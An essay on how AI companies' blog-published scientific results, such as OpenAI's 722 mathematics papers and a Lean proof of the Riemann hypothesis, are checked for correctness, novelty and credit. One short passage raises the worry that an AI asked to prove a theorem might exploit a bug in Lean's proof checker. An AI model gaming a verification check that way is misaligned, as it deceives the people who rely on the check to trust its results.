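A finding published on a blog needs as much checking as any other, but the work falls to outsiders, who have no editor to recruit them and no deadline to meet. Preprint servers have trouble with volume. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review, because AI had made such papers quick to write and the server's volunteer moderators could not keep up.

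### What blogs do better

Referees traditionally send their reports to an editor in private, so a sharp criticism may never reach anyone but the editor and the authors. When researchers discuss a blog post in public, other readers can learn from the objections, answer them and see who made them. The discussion can begin on the day of publication and continue for years, whereas referees normally stop once the editor has decided.

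Company blogs get only part of this advantage. The main research sites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no comment section, so people argue about the posts on social media and specialist forums, where later readers may not find the discussion. Many posts attract no expert comment, a problem that the orthopaedic editors also found with medical preprints. Meanwhile, some peer-reviewed venues have become more open. ICLR puts its reviews online and lets anyone add a comment, and Nature decided in June 2025 to publish the referees' reports for all newly submitted research papers it accepts.

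Web pages have a clearer advantage in format, as Distill showed before it stopped publishing new work. On Queen and Zou's page, readers can select a research area or a result and browse the claims behind it. A printed table of 50 findings would be much harder to explore. A web page can also explain a result to non-specialists, which the compressed style of a conference paper rarely allows. Authors can get these benefits without giving up peer review, since many reviewed machine learning papers have an accompanying blog post.

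Ghosh thinks the main issue is whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to verify its results and build on them, not whether it publishes in a journal or on a blog. By that standard, a blog post with working code is better than a journal article without it. Most leading companies would fail that standard wherever they published, since they rarely release their training code.

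When a model's weights are released, outsiders can test how it behaves, but they cannot necessarily tell why it performs well. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports on models with open weights. Twelve contained no claim of a new design or training method, and the other 28 contained 73 such claims in total. For 34 of the claims, or 47%, the report included no comparison with a model that lacked the new feature. For another 20, the models compared also differed in other ways. If a company introduces a new training method and doubles the training data at the same time, readers cannot tell from a higher score which change helped.

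That leaves at most 19 claims, about a quarter, with a comparison that isolated the new feature. To test the rest, an outsider would often have to train two versions of the model, and few universities can afford that for a large one. Asking for the missing comparison is an ordinary part of a referee's job. Ghosh is right that open materials matter more than the venue's name, but the venue still matters if its referees make authors run an experiment that only those authors can afford.

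### Altman's defence of OpenAI's releases

OpenAI published hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results in October 2026, faster than mathematicians could check and explain them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the releases on 29 October in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint. Landymore's *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians* (2026) reports that he expressed sympathy for mathematicians but refused to slow down, arguing that the world deserves to understand how the universe works. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* quotes him as saying that "we should not be sitting on a major fundamental science discovery".

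Altman's second reason had more to do with OpenAI's own research. He admitted that the effort had got out of control for a while, but said that this was deliberate and necessary to find the models' limits, according to TecStudio's *OpenAI reconhece bagunça na matemática, mas não vai desacelerar, diz Altman* (2026), a Brazilian report based on The Verge's coverage. Staff had used an internal chat channel to give the models the hardest problems they could find. OpenAI spent hundreds of millions of dollars on mathematics, including about $10 million on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It spent the $10 million to see how far a large group of AI agents could get by working together, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview.

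Wanting to share knowledge is a reason to release a proof promptly and explain it well. Testing the models is a reason to attempt many hard problems, but once the test is over, OpenAI has no scientific need to announce the answers in bulk. Critics who see the discoveries as advertising can point to this lack of need. But if OpenAI had kept the proofs to itself, mathematicians would have known less.

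According to TecStudio, mathematicians complain about poor attribution, missing context, insufficient checking and summaries that are hard to follow. OpenAI could address all of these without submitting to a journal. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reports that on 26 October OpenAI announced a new approach in which it gives results to outside experts, whom it calls "shepherds", to complete. OpenAI announced three advances that day but withheld the details of one, a result on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical basis of modern particle physics. It said the experts it had consulted recommended waiting.

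An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had previously consulted objected to the delay. In a statement quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, the group said that everyone should have the same access while understanding develops. OpenAI had explained that it was waiting for a Lean formalisation. The group replied that the formalisation was now finished by the company's own account, so no scientific reason for delay remained. The mathematicians wanted this result published sooner than OpenAI did, and Altman's own principle supported their position. When the interviewer asked whether OpenAI had other unreleased discoveries, Altman said that of course it did.

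## Who checks whether a result posted by a company is correct?

When a company posts a proof on its own website, no editor sends it to referees, so checking depends on other people choosing to do it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical papers at once, fewer than half of them with proofs that a computer could check. Five weeks later, nobody had yet run the basic checks on many of the papers. On 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was written entirely in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and other people established within a day that it was correct.

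### OpenAI's release of 6 October

An unreleased OpenAI model wrote the October papers. The company put them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and introduced them in a short post, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI said the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

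The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). By that count, the model fully solved about 235 problems, or 6% of those it was given.

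OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three the next day, so some accounts give the total as 719. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one paper contained a sign error, such as a plus where there should be a minus. The error invalidated an argument in that paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, gives a figure of more than 350 findings, which appears to count problems, not papers.

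By 10 October, 14 other papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Together with the three withdrawn papers, they make up about 2% of the release. This figure is a minimum, because it includes only errors found in the first four days, and nobody knows how many of the papers a specialist had read closely by then.

Estimates of how much of the release OpenAI formalised also vary. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, says around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. It also mentions 290 theorems with Lean code, which would be 40% of 722. The counts may differ because OpenAI had promised to add formalisations as it obtained them, or because some people counted papers and others counted theorems. On any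 of these figures, roughly 400 or more papers had no computer-checked proof of their main result.

The three withdrawn papers were among those without Lean code. OpenAI had warned about such papers in the repository's notes, writing that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website.

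### What a Lean check guarantees

A formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Human referees never go that far. They look for mistakes in the steps that seem risky and trust the author on much of the rest. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from a short list of axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof.

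The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Buzzard therefore recommends four tests before anyone believes that Lean has confirmed a paper, especially if an AI system wrote the code. The formal statement must match the theorem in the paper, Lean must process all of the code without errors, the code must prove that exact formal statement, and independent checking programs must accept the proof.

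Compiling a formal proof can require a very large computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines. He isolated the code from the rest of his machine, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files, but the machine ran out of memory while compiling it. He told the company that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

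The first test always falls to people, and how hard it is depends on the theorem.

### The quasi-Riemann statement

The best-known result in the October release, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is one of the easiest to check in this way. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood "trivial" cases, every complex number at which this function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had long known that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, but they had ruled out only a narrowing sliver of that range.

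In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The number of primes below x therefore differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x to the power 7/8. For x = 10²⁴, that limit is about 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² under the full Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that a human who had done this would receive an instant Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

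The formal statement takes up only nine lines, Leech and colleagues report. Cut down to its core, such a statement looks something like this:

```
theorem quasi_riemann (s : ℂ) (hs : s.re > 7 / 8) :
    riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

Here ℂ is the set of complex numbers and s.re is the real part of s, so the theorem is that the zeta function of s is not zero if the real part of s is greater than 7/8. A reader who knows the subject can compare this with the paper's claim in a few minutes, without reading the proof.

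Lean gives good protection against a slip that makes a theorem false, but none against a slip that makes it too easy to prove. If the author had typed 8/7 by mistake, Lean would accept a correct proof of that statement, but mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that the function has no zeros there. If the author had typed 1/8, the statement would be false, because the function has zeros with real part 1/2, and no valid proof could exist for Lean to accept.

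The definition of riemannZeta also needs checking. An author could define riemannZeta as a function that always equals 1, and the theorem would then be true but worthless. OpenAI used the definition from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which human experts check, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. They also link to an outside replication of the check.

### When the formal statement is long, or about something else

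Many theorems involve objects that Mathlib doesn't yet define, so the author has to supply the definitions, and a reader has to check them too. Buzzard gives two extreme cases from outside the October release. One is a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The other is a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of symmetry.

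| Theorem | What a person has to read to confirm the formal statement |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | A short definition already in Mathlib |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Nine lines that use Mathlib's definition of the zeta function |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions, scattered through more than 250,000 |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib |

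Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions behind Axiom's theorem. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are correct is that the proof works. This is reasonable, since a random mistake in the definition of a complicated group would probably make the theorem false. But a working proof is weaker evidence than a careful reading, because a mistake could also make the theorem easier to prove.

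In the October release, the more common problem was that the Lean code stated a different theorem from the paper's main result. Buzzard found this in around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer quoted Buzzard's finding and said they believed the Lean code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a problem in topology, has the same defect.

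OpenAI had said only that this was Lean code to go with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete. But someone who sees a "Lean" label next to a famous conjecture will naturally assume that a computer has checked the conjecture. A referee would have noticed the mismatch only by reading the code, which few journals ask referees to do.

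On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later Buzzard reported that the four tests were still incomplete for many of the papers. He had no reason to expect failures and saw nothing to stop anyone from finishing the tests.

### Could Lean itself be wrong?

Lean's kernel is a program, and programs have bugs. A bug that lets the kernel accept a false proof is called a soundness bug. For years people found very few. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published two reports on kernel bugs that August.

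This raised the worry that an AI system told to prove a hard theorem might look for a bug to exploit instead. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, calls the concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He had never seen an agent try this unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

The standard precaution is to run the same proof through several checking programs written by different people, since the programs are unlikely to share a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four extra checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that everything it accepts is consistent, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The remaining risk is a fault in the software used to build con-leche, so Breitner produced a second version, con-ron, in another programming language. By late 2026, a false result was therefore much more likely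 to be accepted because nobody had read the statement properly than because of a mistake in Lean's core.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the November proof with the company's Claude model and released it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that it came with a four-page note on his own website and no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second, day and night.

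Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had examined before this proof existed. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor the point 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Alpöge could not have altered it to suit his proof, so other mathematicians could go straight to the mechanical tests.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran many of these tests and published the results. By the evening of 20 November, Sutherland (2026) had reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. The code relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean lets an author declare new axioms, which could in principle include the theorem itself. An independent checker called nanoda accepted the full proof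 after 28 minutes on a large machine, and con-leche accepted it in just over three.

Sutherland's log also lists the checks that didn't succeed at first or hadn't finished. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, but a newer version of con-leche accepted it. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and passed them after Sutherland raised the limit. Two other tests were still running when he posted the page.

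To check that the code proved the right theorem, volunteers stated the theorem in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared that statement with the one Alpöge had proved. Otherwise, a change hidden in the 17 million lines of code could have redefined a familiar symbol without anyone noticing.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and proof were correct and that all four of Buzzard's tests had succeeded. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. The checkers had worked from an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered with them.

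Claude found the proof with Alpöge and was also involved in checking it. It had written con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Lean's official kernel and several third-party checkers gave the same result as con-leche, so the case for the proof does not depend only on a checker that Claude wrote. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can also download the files and repeat the test.

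A shorter version, of 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November. The community's certificate predates the shorter version, but the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that version with separate computer checks. The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, so it includes everything that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann paper had established about zeros six weeks earlier.

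No journal took part in this, and it is hard to see how one could have helped check whether the proof was correct. A referee could not have read the proof, and a referee's approval would have been much weaker evidence than the agreement of several checkers. The checking was fast partly because the problem is famous. People with large computers set aside other work to test a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they won't do that for the average result in a batch of 372. It also helped that the statement was already in Mathlib.

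### A correct proof and a documented method

*Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026), published on 7 October, pairs remarks by Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, with remarks by Tao, a mathematician. Marcus objected to the October release for a different reason, which was that OpenAI had not described its procedure or the model's design, training or failure rate. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had produced each proof in one attempt or had revised it repeatedly using Lean's feedback until it worked. He wrote that the work "would never pass peer review".

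This objection doesn't affect the theorems, because a proof is correct or incorrect however its author found it, and mathematics journals don't ask authors to describe their failed attempts. But it does affect what people can learn about AI from the release. Marcus pointed out that the model might be a step towards general intelligence, or it might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that works only where a computer can check the answers. A machine learning conference would expect a paper to describe the method well enough for readers to judge between these possibilities.

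OpenAI had disclosed roughly how many problems it tried, so Marcus was wrong to say that nothing was known about the failure rate. But a 9% success rate depends heavily on how the company chose the problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had given a 45% rate in an earlier announcement.

The rest of the objection is well supported. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces" because they are compressed accounts, not a record of what the model did. Outsiders could not rerun the prompts because OpenAI had not released the model, though it said it was working to do so.

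The quasi-Riemann proof is the most impressive result in the release and the one readers would most want documented, but its documentation was the poorest. OpenAI says the proof did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it required far more than three hours of computing. The proof is therefore poor evidence of what the model can do with one prompt and a few hours, although it is among the best checked.

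A proof can also be correct without anyone understanding it. Alpöge's first release made mathematicians certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true but explained very little about why, and the Lean community ended its certificate by looking forward to work that would explain the new ideas. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes of the October papers in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, some of practical value. Neither a Lean certificate nor a referee's report provides that understanding, though referees often make authors explain their work better.

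### Who reads the rest?

People have to check the papers without Lean proofs, and there are too many to check quickly. At one week per paper, one specialist would need nearly eight years to check 400 papers, and many would take longer than a week. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of the average result at very roughly $100 to $1,000, so a paper may well cost less to produce than to check.

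The papers also depend on one another. OpenAI's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other results from the same release. Anyone who wants to be sure of it has to read all three papers. A sign error in one of the three withdrawn papers also led to the withdrawal of the other two, which depended on it.

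Most of the mathematicians who started this work were not asked or paid to do it. The catalogue on Fortnow's website covers 188 of the papers, mainly in theoretical computer science and combinatorics, and marks which problems have Lean proofs. Buzzard read through Lean code to see which theorems it stated. Both efforts cover part of an editor's job, which is to find out what a paper claims before experts spend time on it.

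In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay published by Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, complains that people treated the problems as solved on the day of release, before mathematicians could verify the solutions. Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but he regards that belief as an appeal to authority. He says he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

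That standard is too strict for deciding what to rely on. Mathematicians constantly use theorems whose proofs they haven't read, and several independent checkers are a better authority than most. Friedman has a stronger argument about how people learn mathematics. He describes proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a sceptic who resists it, and recalls that his teachers challenged him even when they didn't really doubt the answer. Lean can find gaps in a proof, as the sceptic does, but people don't get better at mathematics by watching it accept a file.

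The Association for Human Mathematics rejected the whole undertaking and accused OpenAI of disregarding the norms that keep mathematics trustworthy. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Tao republished on his blog. Aaronson reports that people on social media mocked that sentence, and he compares it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had requested his identities. He adds that the association does not speak for the whole field, though he too wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better.

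Aaronson is right that nobody needs permission to prove a theorem. But Ramanujan wrote to one professor, who could choose whether to reply. OpenAI published 722 papers in a single day, and specialists could hardly ignore an answer to a problem they were working on. A doctoral student halfway through a thesis on one of those problems would have to find out quickly whether the paper was right, whether or not anyone paid for the time.

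Journals also rely on unpaid labour, since referees in mathematics usually work for free and may spend months on a long proof. But editors screen out weak papers before asking referees, who can say no. Human mathematicians also write slowly, which limits how much checking any one of them can demand of the others. An AI system removes that limit wherever its owner publishes, and hundreds of simultaneous submissions would have overwhelmed the journals too.

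In its October post, OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI. These may help people understand the quasi-Riemann proof, but they are unlikely to get every minor paper in the repository read.

More formalisation would shift more of the checking from readers to the company's computers. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), by seven specialists in formal mathematics, supports more formalisation but warns against haste. It argues that a large, well-coordinated effort could greatly expand discovery, while a poor one would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. For example, a faulty definition in a widely used library could affect every later theorem that relies on it. People would still have to read the statements and definitions, but for most theorems that is far less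 work than reading the proof. OpenAI could have spared mathematicians much of the checking by waiting to publish each paper until its main theorem had a Lean proof.

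## Who decides whether a company's discovery is new, and who gets the credit?

A proof can pass every check in Lean and still use an argument that somebody else published ten years earlier. Journals therefore ask referees whether a result is correct, whether it is new, and whether the authors have cited the work they used. When a company announces a discovery on its own website, other researchers consider these questions publicly afterwards. The first to object are often people whose work the company did not cite, since they are the most likely to recognise it.

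Journal referees sometimes fail to notice that a finding isn't new. In 1994 the medical journal Diabetes Care published a paper on a supposedly new way to calculate the area under a curve. Readers wrote in to point out that it was the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in introductory calculus. But an editor can send a paper to someone who knows the field before the public hears of it, and authors who expect this have good reason to cite earlier work.

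In October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved several open Erdős problems, questions left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", Futurism reported. The model had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that contained the solutions. Bloom had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers.

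### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a post presenting results from Astra, then its next major model. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices. Staff then used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts and to formalise each one in Lean. The complaints that followed were mainly about originality and credit rather than errors.

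One result concerns sphere packing, the question of how much of a space equal balls can fill without overlapping. Oranges in a greengrocer's pyramid fill about 74% of the space, and no arrangement fills more. In 1,000 dimensions nobody knows the best arrangement, so mathematicians prove upper bounds, densities that no packing can exceed. In 1978 two Soviet mathematicians proved that the density in n dimensions is at most about 2^(−0.599n). OpenAI's result was the first improvement to the general bound since then, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

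Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, recognised part of the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the proof depends on an argument that OpenAI presented as its own but that Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. Miller accused the company of deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others". He said the behaviour looked systematic and pointed to research misconduct.

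Another result settled a question about groups. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. Roughly, a group is sofic if shuffles of a finite set can approximate it as closely as desired. For example, the whole numbers under addition can be represented by people moving around a large circle of chairs, where the number 3 means that everyone moves three seats clockwise. Moving three seats and then four has the same effect as moving seven, and any two different numbers give different shuffles if the circle is large enough. For other groups, the approximation is allowed to fail at a small share of the chairs, as long as some larger set of chairs can make that share as small as desired.

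The mathematician Mikhail Gromov introduced sofic groups in 1999. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), every group anyone had examined was sofic, but nobody could prove that all groups were. Astra constructed a group that isn't sofic.

The key step in Astra's proof combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, a co-author of the 2019 paper, summarised the proof on a forum for mathematicians and called it "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the result had stunned him until he read it as he would a human's paper. He and some colleagues then found it less novel than it had first seemed. But human mathematicians often combine published ideas too. Both papers had been available for seven years and experts had not settled the question, so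 combining them was a real contribution.

OpenAI's announcement obscured how much the result relied on earlier work. It said that the ten problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". This may have been literally true of soficity, since nobody had found a non-sofic group or proved that none exists. But two recent papers had supplied the main ideas, and readers of the announcement would naturally conclude that the field was stuck. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in their paper, and he blamed "the big PR machine" for the impression the announcement gave. OpenAI later made the wording more accurate, but the news had already spread.

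An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. The company planned to make small updates to the paper that week. Mathematicians normally fix a missing citation by adding it, and doing so here would address much of Miller's complaint.

It wouldn't settle whether the omission was misconduct. American federal research rules, which cover government-funded work, count plagiarism as misconduct only if someone commits it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A language model can reproduce an argument from its training data without any record of the source, or work it out again, and the staff may not have recognised it. Miller's charge that OpenAI acted deliberately is therefore hard to prove. Carelessness is easier to argue, because OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts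 and were responsible for looking for earlier work. Spending a few days with specialists would have been a small effort given the importance of the results.

In its post, OpenAI discussed attribution only as a choice between human and machine. It argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the work was done. That principle gives no credit to the people whose published ideas the machine used. OpenAI also respectfully mentioned the Leiden Declaration, a statement about AI in which mathematicians ask researchers to put effort into proper attribution, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*.

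OpenAI had handled an earlier result better. In May 2026 it announced that a model had disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, and it published comments from several experts alongside the announcement (Scientific American, *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). Even experts the company picks can recognize a familiar argument before the announcement goes out.

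### Navier–Stokes and the NYU mathematician

TechCrunch reported the next dispute under the headline "OpenAI fought dirty on career-making math problem, says NYU mathematician". The mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had solved a problem about the Euler equations with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic number theorist who would release the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is closely related and more famous.

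The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

```
∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,     ∇ · u = 0
```

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (how thick it is) and f is any outside force, such as a propeller's push. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smoothly moving fluid can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. A blow-up would show that the equations break down as a description of real fluids, which cannot move infinitely fast.

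The two teams proved different things. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer, and it accepts a blow-up driven by an outside force as long as the force is smooth, with no jumps or sharp corners.

| Equations | Outside force | Who found a blow-up | Position on priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Yes | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI models | OpenAI accepts that they were first |
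| Euler | No | OpenAI's agents | OpenAI describes it as a different result |
| Navier–Stokes, an easier version | Not reported | Buckmaster and Alpöge, in a proof they had not verified | None stated |
| Navier–Stokes, the prize problem | Yes | OpenAI's agents | OpenAI claims it |

According to the programmer Simon Willison, Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's programming agent Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations by 22 August. They planned to spend more time on a readable version.

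OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's own timeline. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open prize problems and several others. Nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" on a call with reporters.

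The two sides spoke on 6 September. OpenAI says it believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too, so it contacted them to offer a simultaneous release and a joint announcement recognising their priority. Buckmaster described a much less friendly exchange, and claimed he was asked "Why would you ruin your career?", according to Live Science. He also said OpenAI made two offers that left out Alpöge, who works for one of its main competitors, Gizmodo reports. Buckmaster published his statement and the pair's results just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

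Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this at a press briefing. He said the company's model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The Navier–Stokes proof did use a method similar to the pair's, but Bubeck said OpenAI had not used their prompts or proofs to prompt its models.

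The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both teams drew on the same published work. Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a blow-up from an infinite series of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution that needs only a smooth force, but in their version the combined force was not smooth. By 2023 they had proved a blow-up of this kind for the Euler equations. The remaining step was to combine the layers while keeping the force smooth, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet while working on it.

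Buckmaster also appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from the work he and Alpöge did with OpenAI's own products, Quanta Magazine reports. OpenAI says that nobody there saw the pair's work before its release and that it did not access any specific user's data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely, but says it can't rule out, that anonymised data derived from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. The pair made their breakthrough about two weeks before OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August, so this is possible given the timing. OpenAI offered to show them all its prompts, which could show what the agents were told, but an investigator would need the training data to find out what the model had already learned.

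OpenAI's account confirms that the rumour mattered. News that a rival has probably succeeded helps a laboratory decide which problems are worth a large effort. Acting on such news is legal and common in science, but laboratories can now do it faster. A human team that heard a rumour would rarely have caught up by the following weekend, so researchers could discuss unfinished work with some confidence that they would publish first.

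The race also made the publications worse. Buckmaster apologised for one of the pair's three papers, which he said could "only be described as AI slop". Some journals try to discourage this kind of haste. Since 2018 PLOS Biology has not counted a result as less new if it is submitted within six months after a competitor publishes the same finding. A company that announces results on its own website can offer a rival a joint release, as OpenAI says it did, but the rival has to trust the company to keep its word.

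Arguments between the two AI-assisted teams also drew attention away from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom both teams had relied on. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that the two were the heroes of the story. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa was happy for Buckmaster but said, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves." OpenAI's announcement refers to the "substantial work by mathematicians and AI researchers" behind the milestone but names neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa.

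### Anthropic's enzyme system

Two weeks later Anthropic faced a similar dispute in biology, where no computer program can certify the result. On 23 September, the company introduced a new laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) and wrote that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. Anthropic posted a preprint on its website the same day, and a version appeared on bioRxiv on 11 October.

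*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that began with one instruction, to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input on a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. They narrowed roughly 200,000 groups of enzymes to 19 reports for people to read. One agent was reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria when it noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats and checked known systems and earlier papers for anything similar before reporting the pattern.

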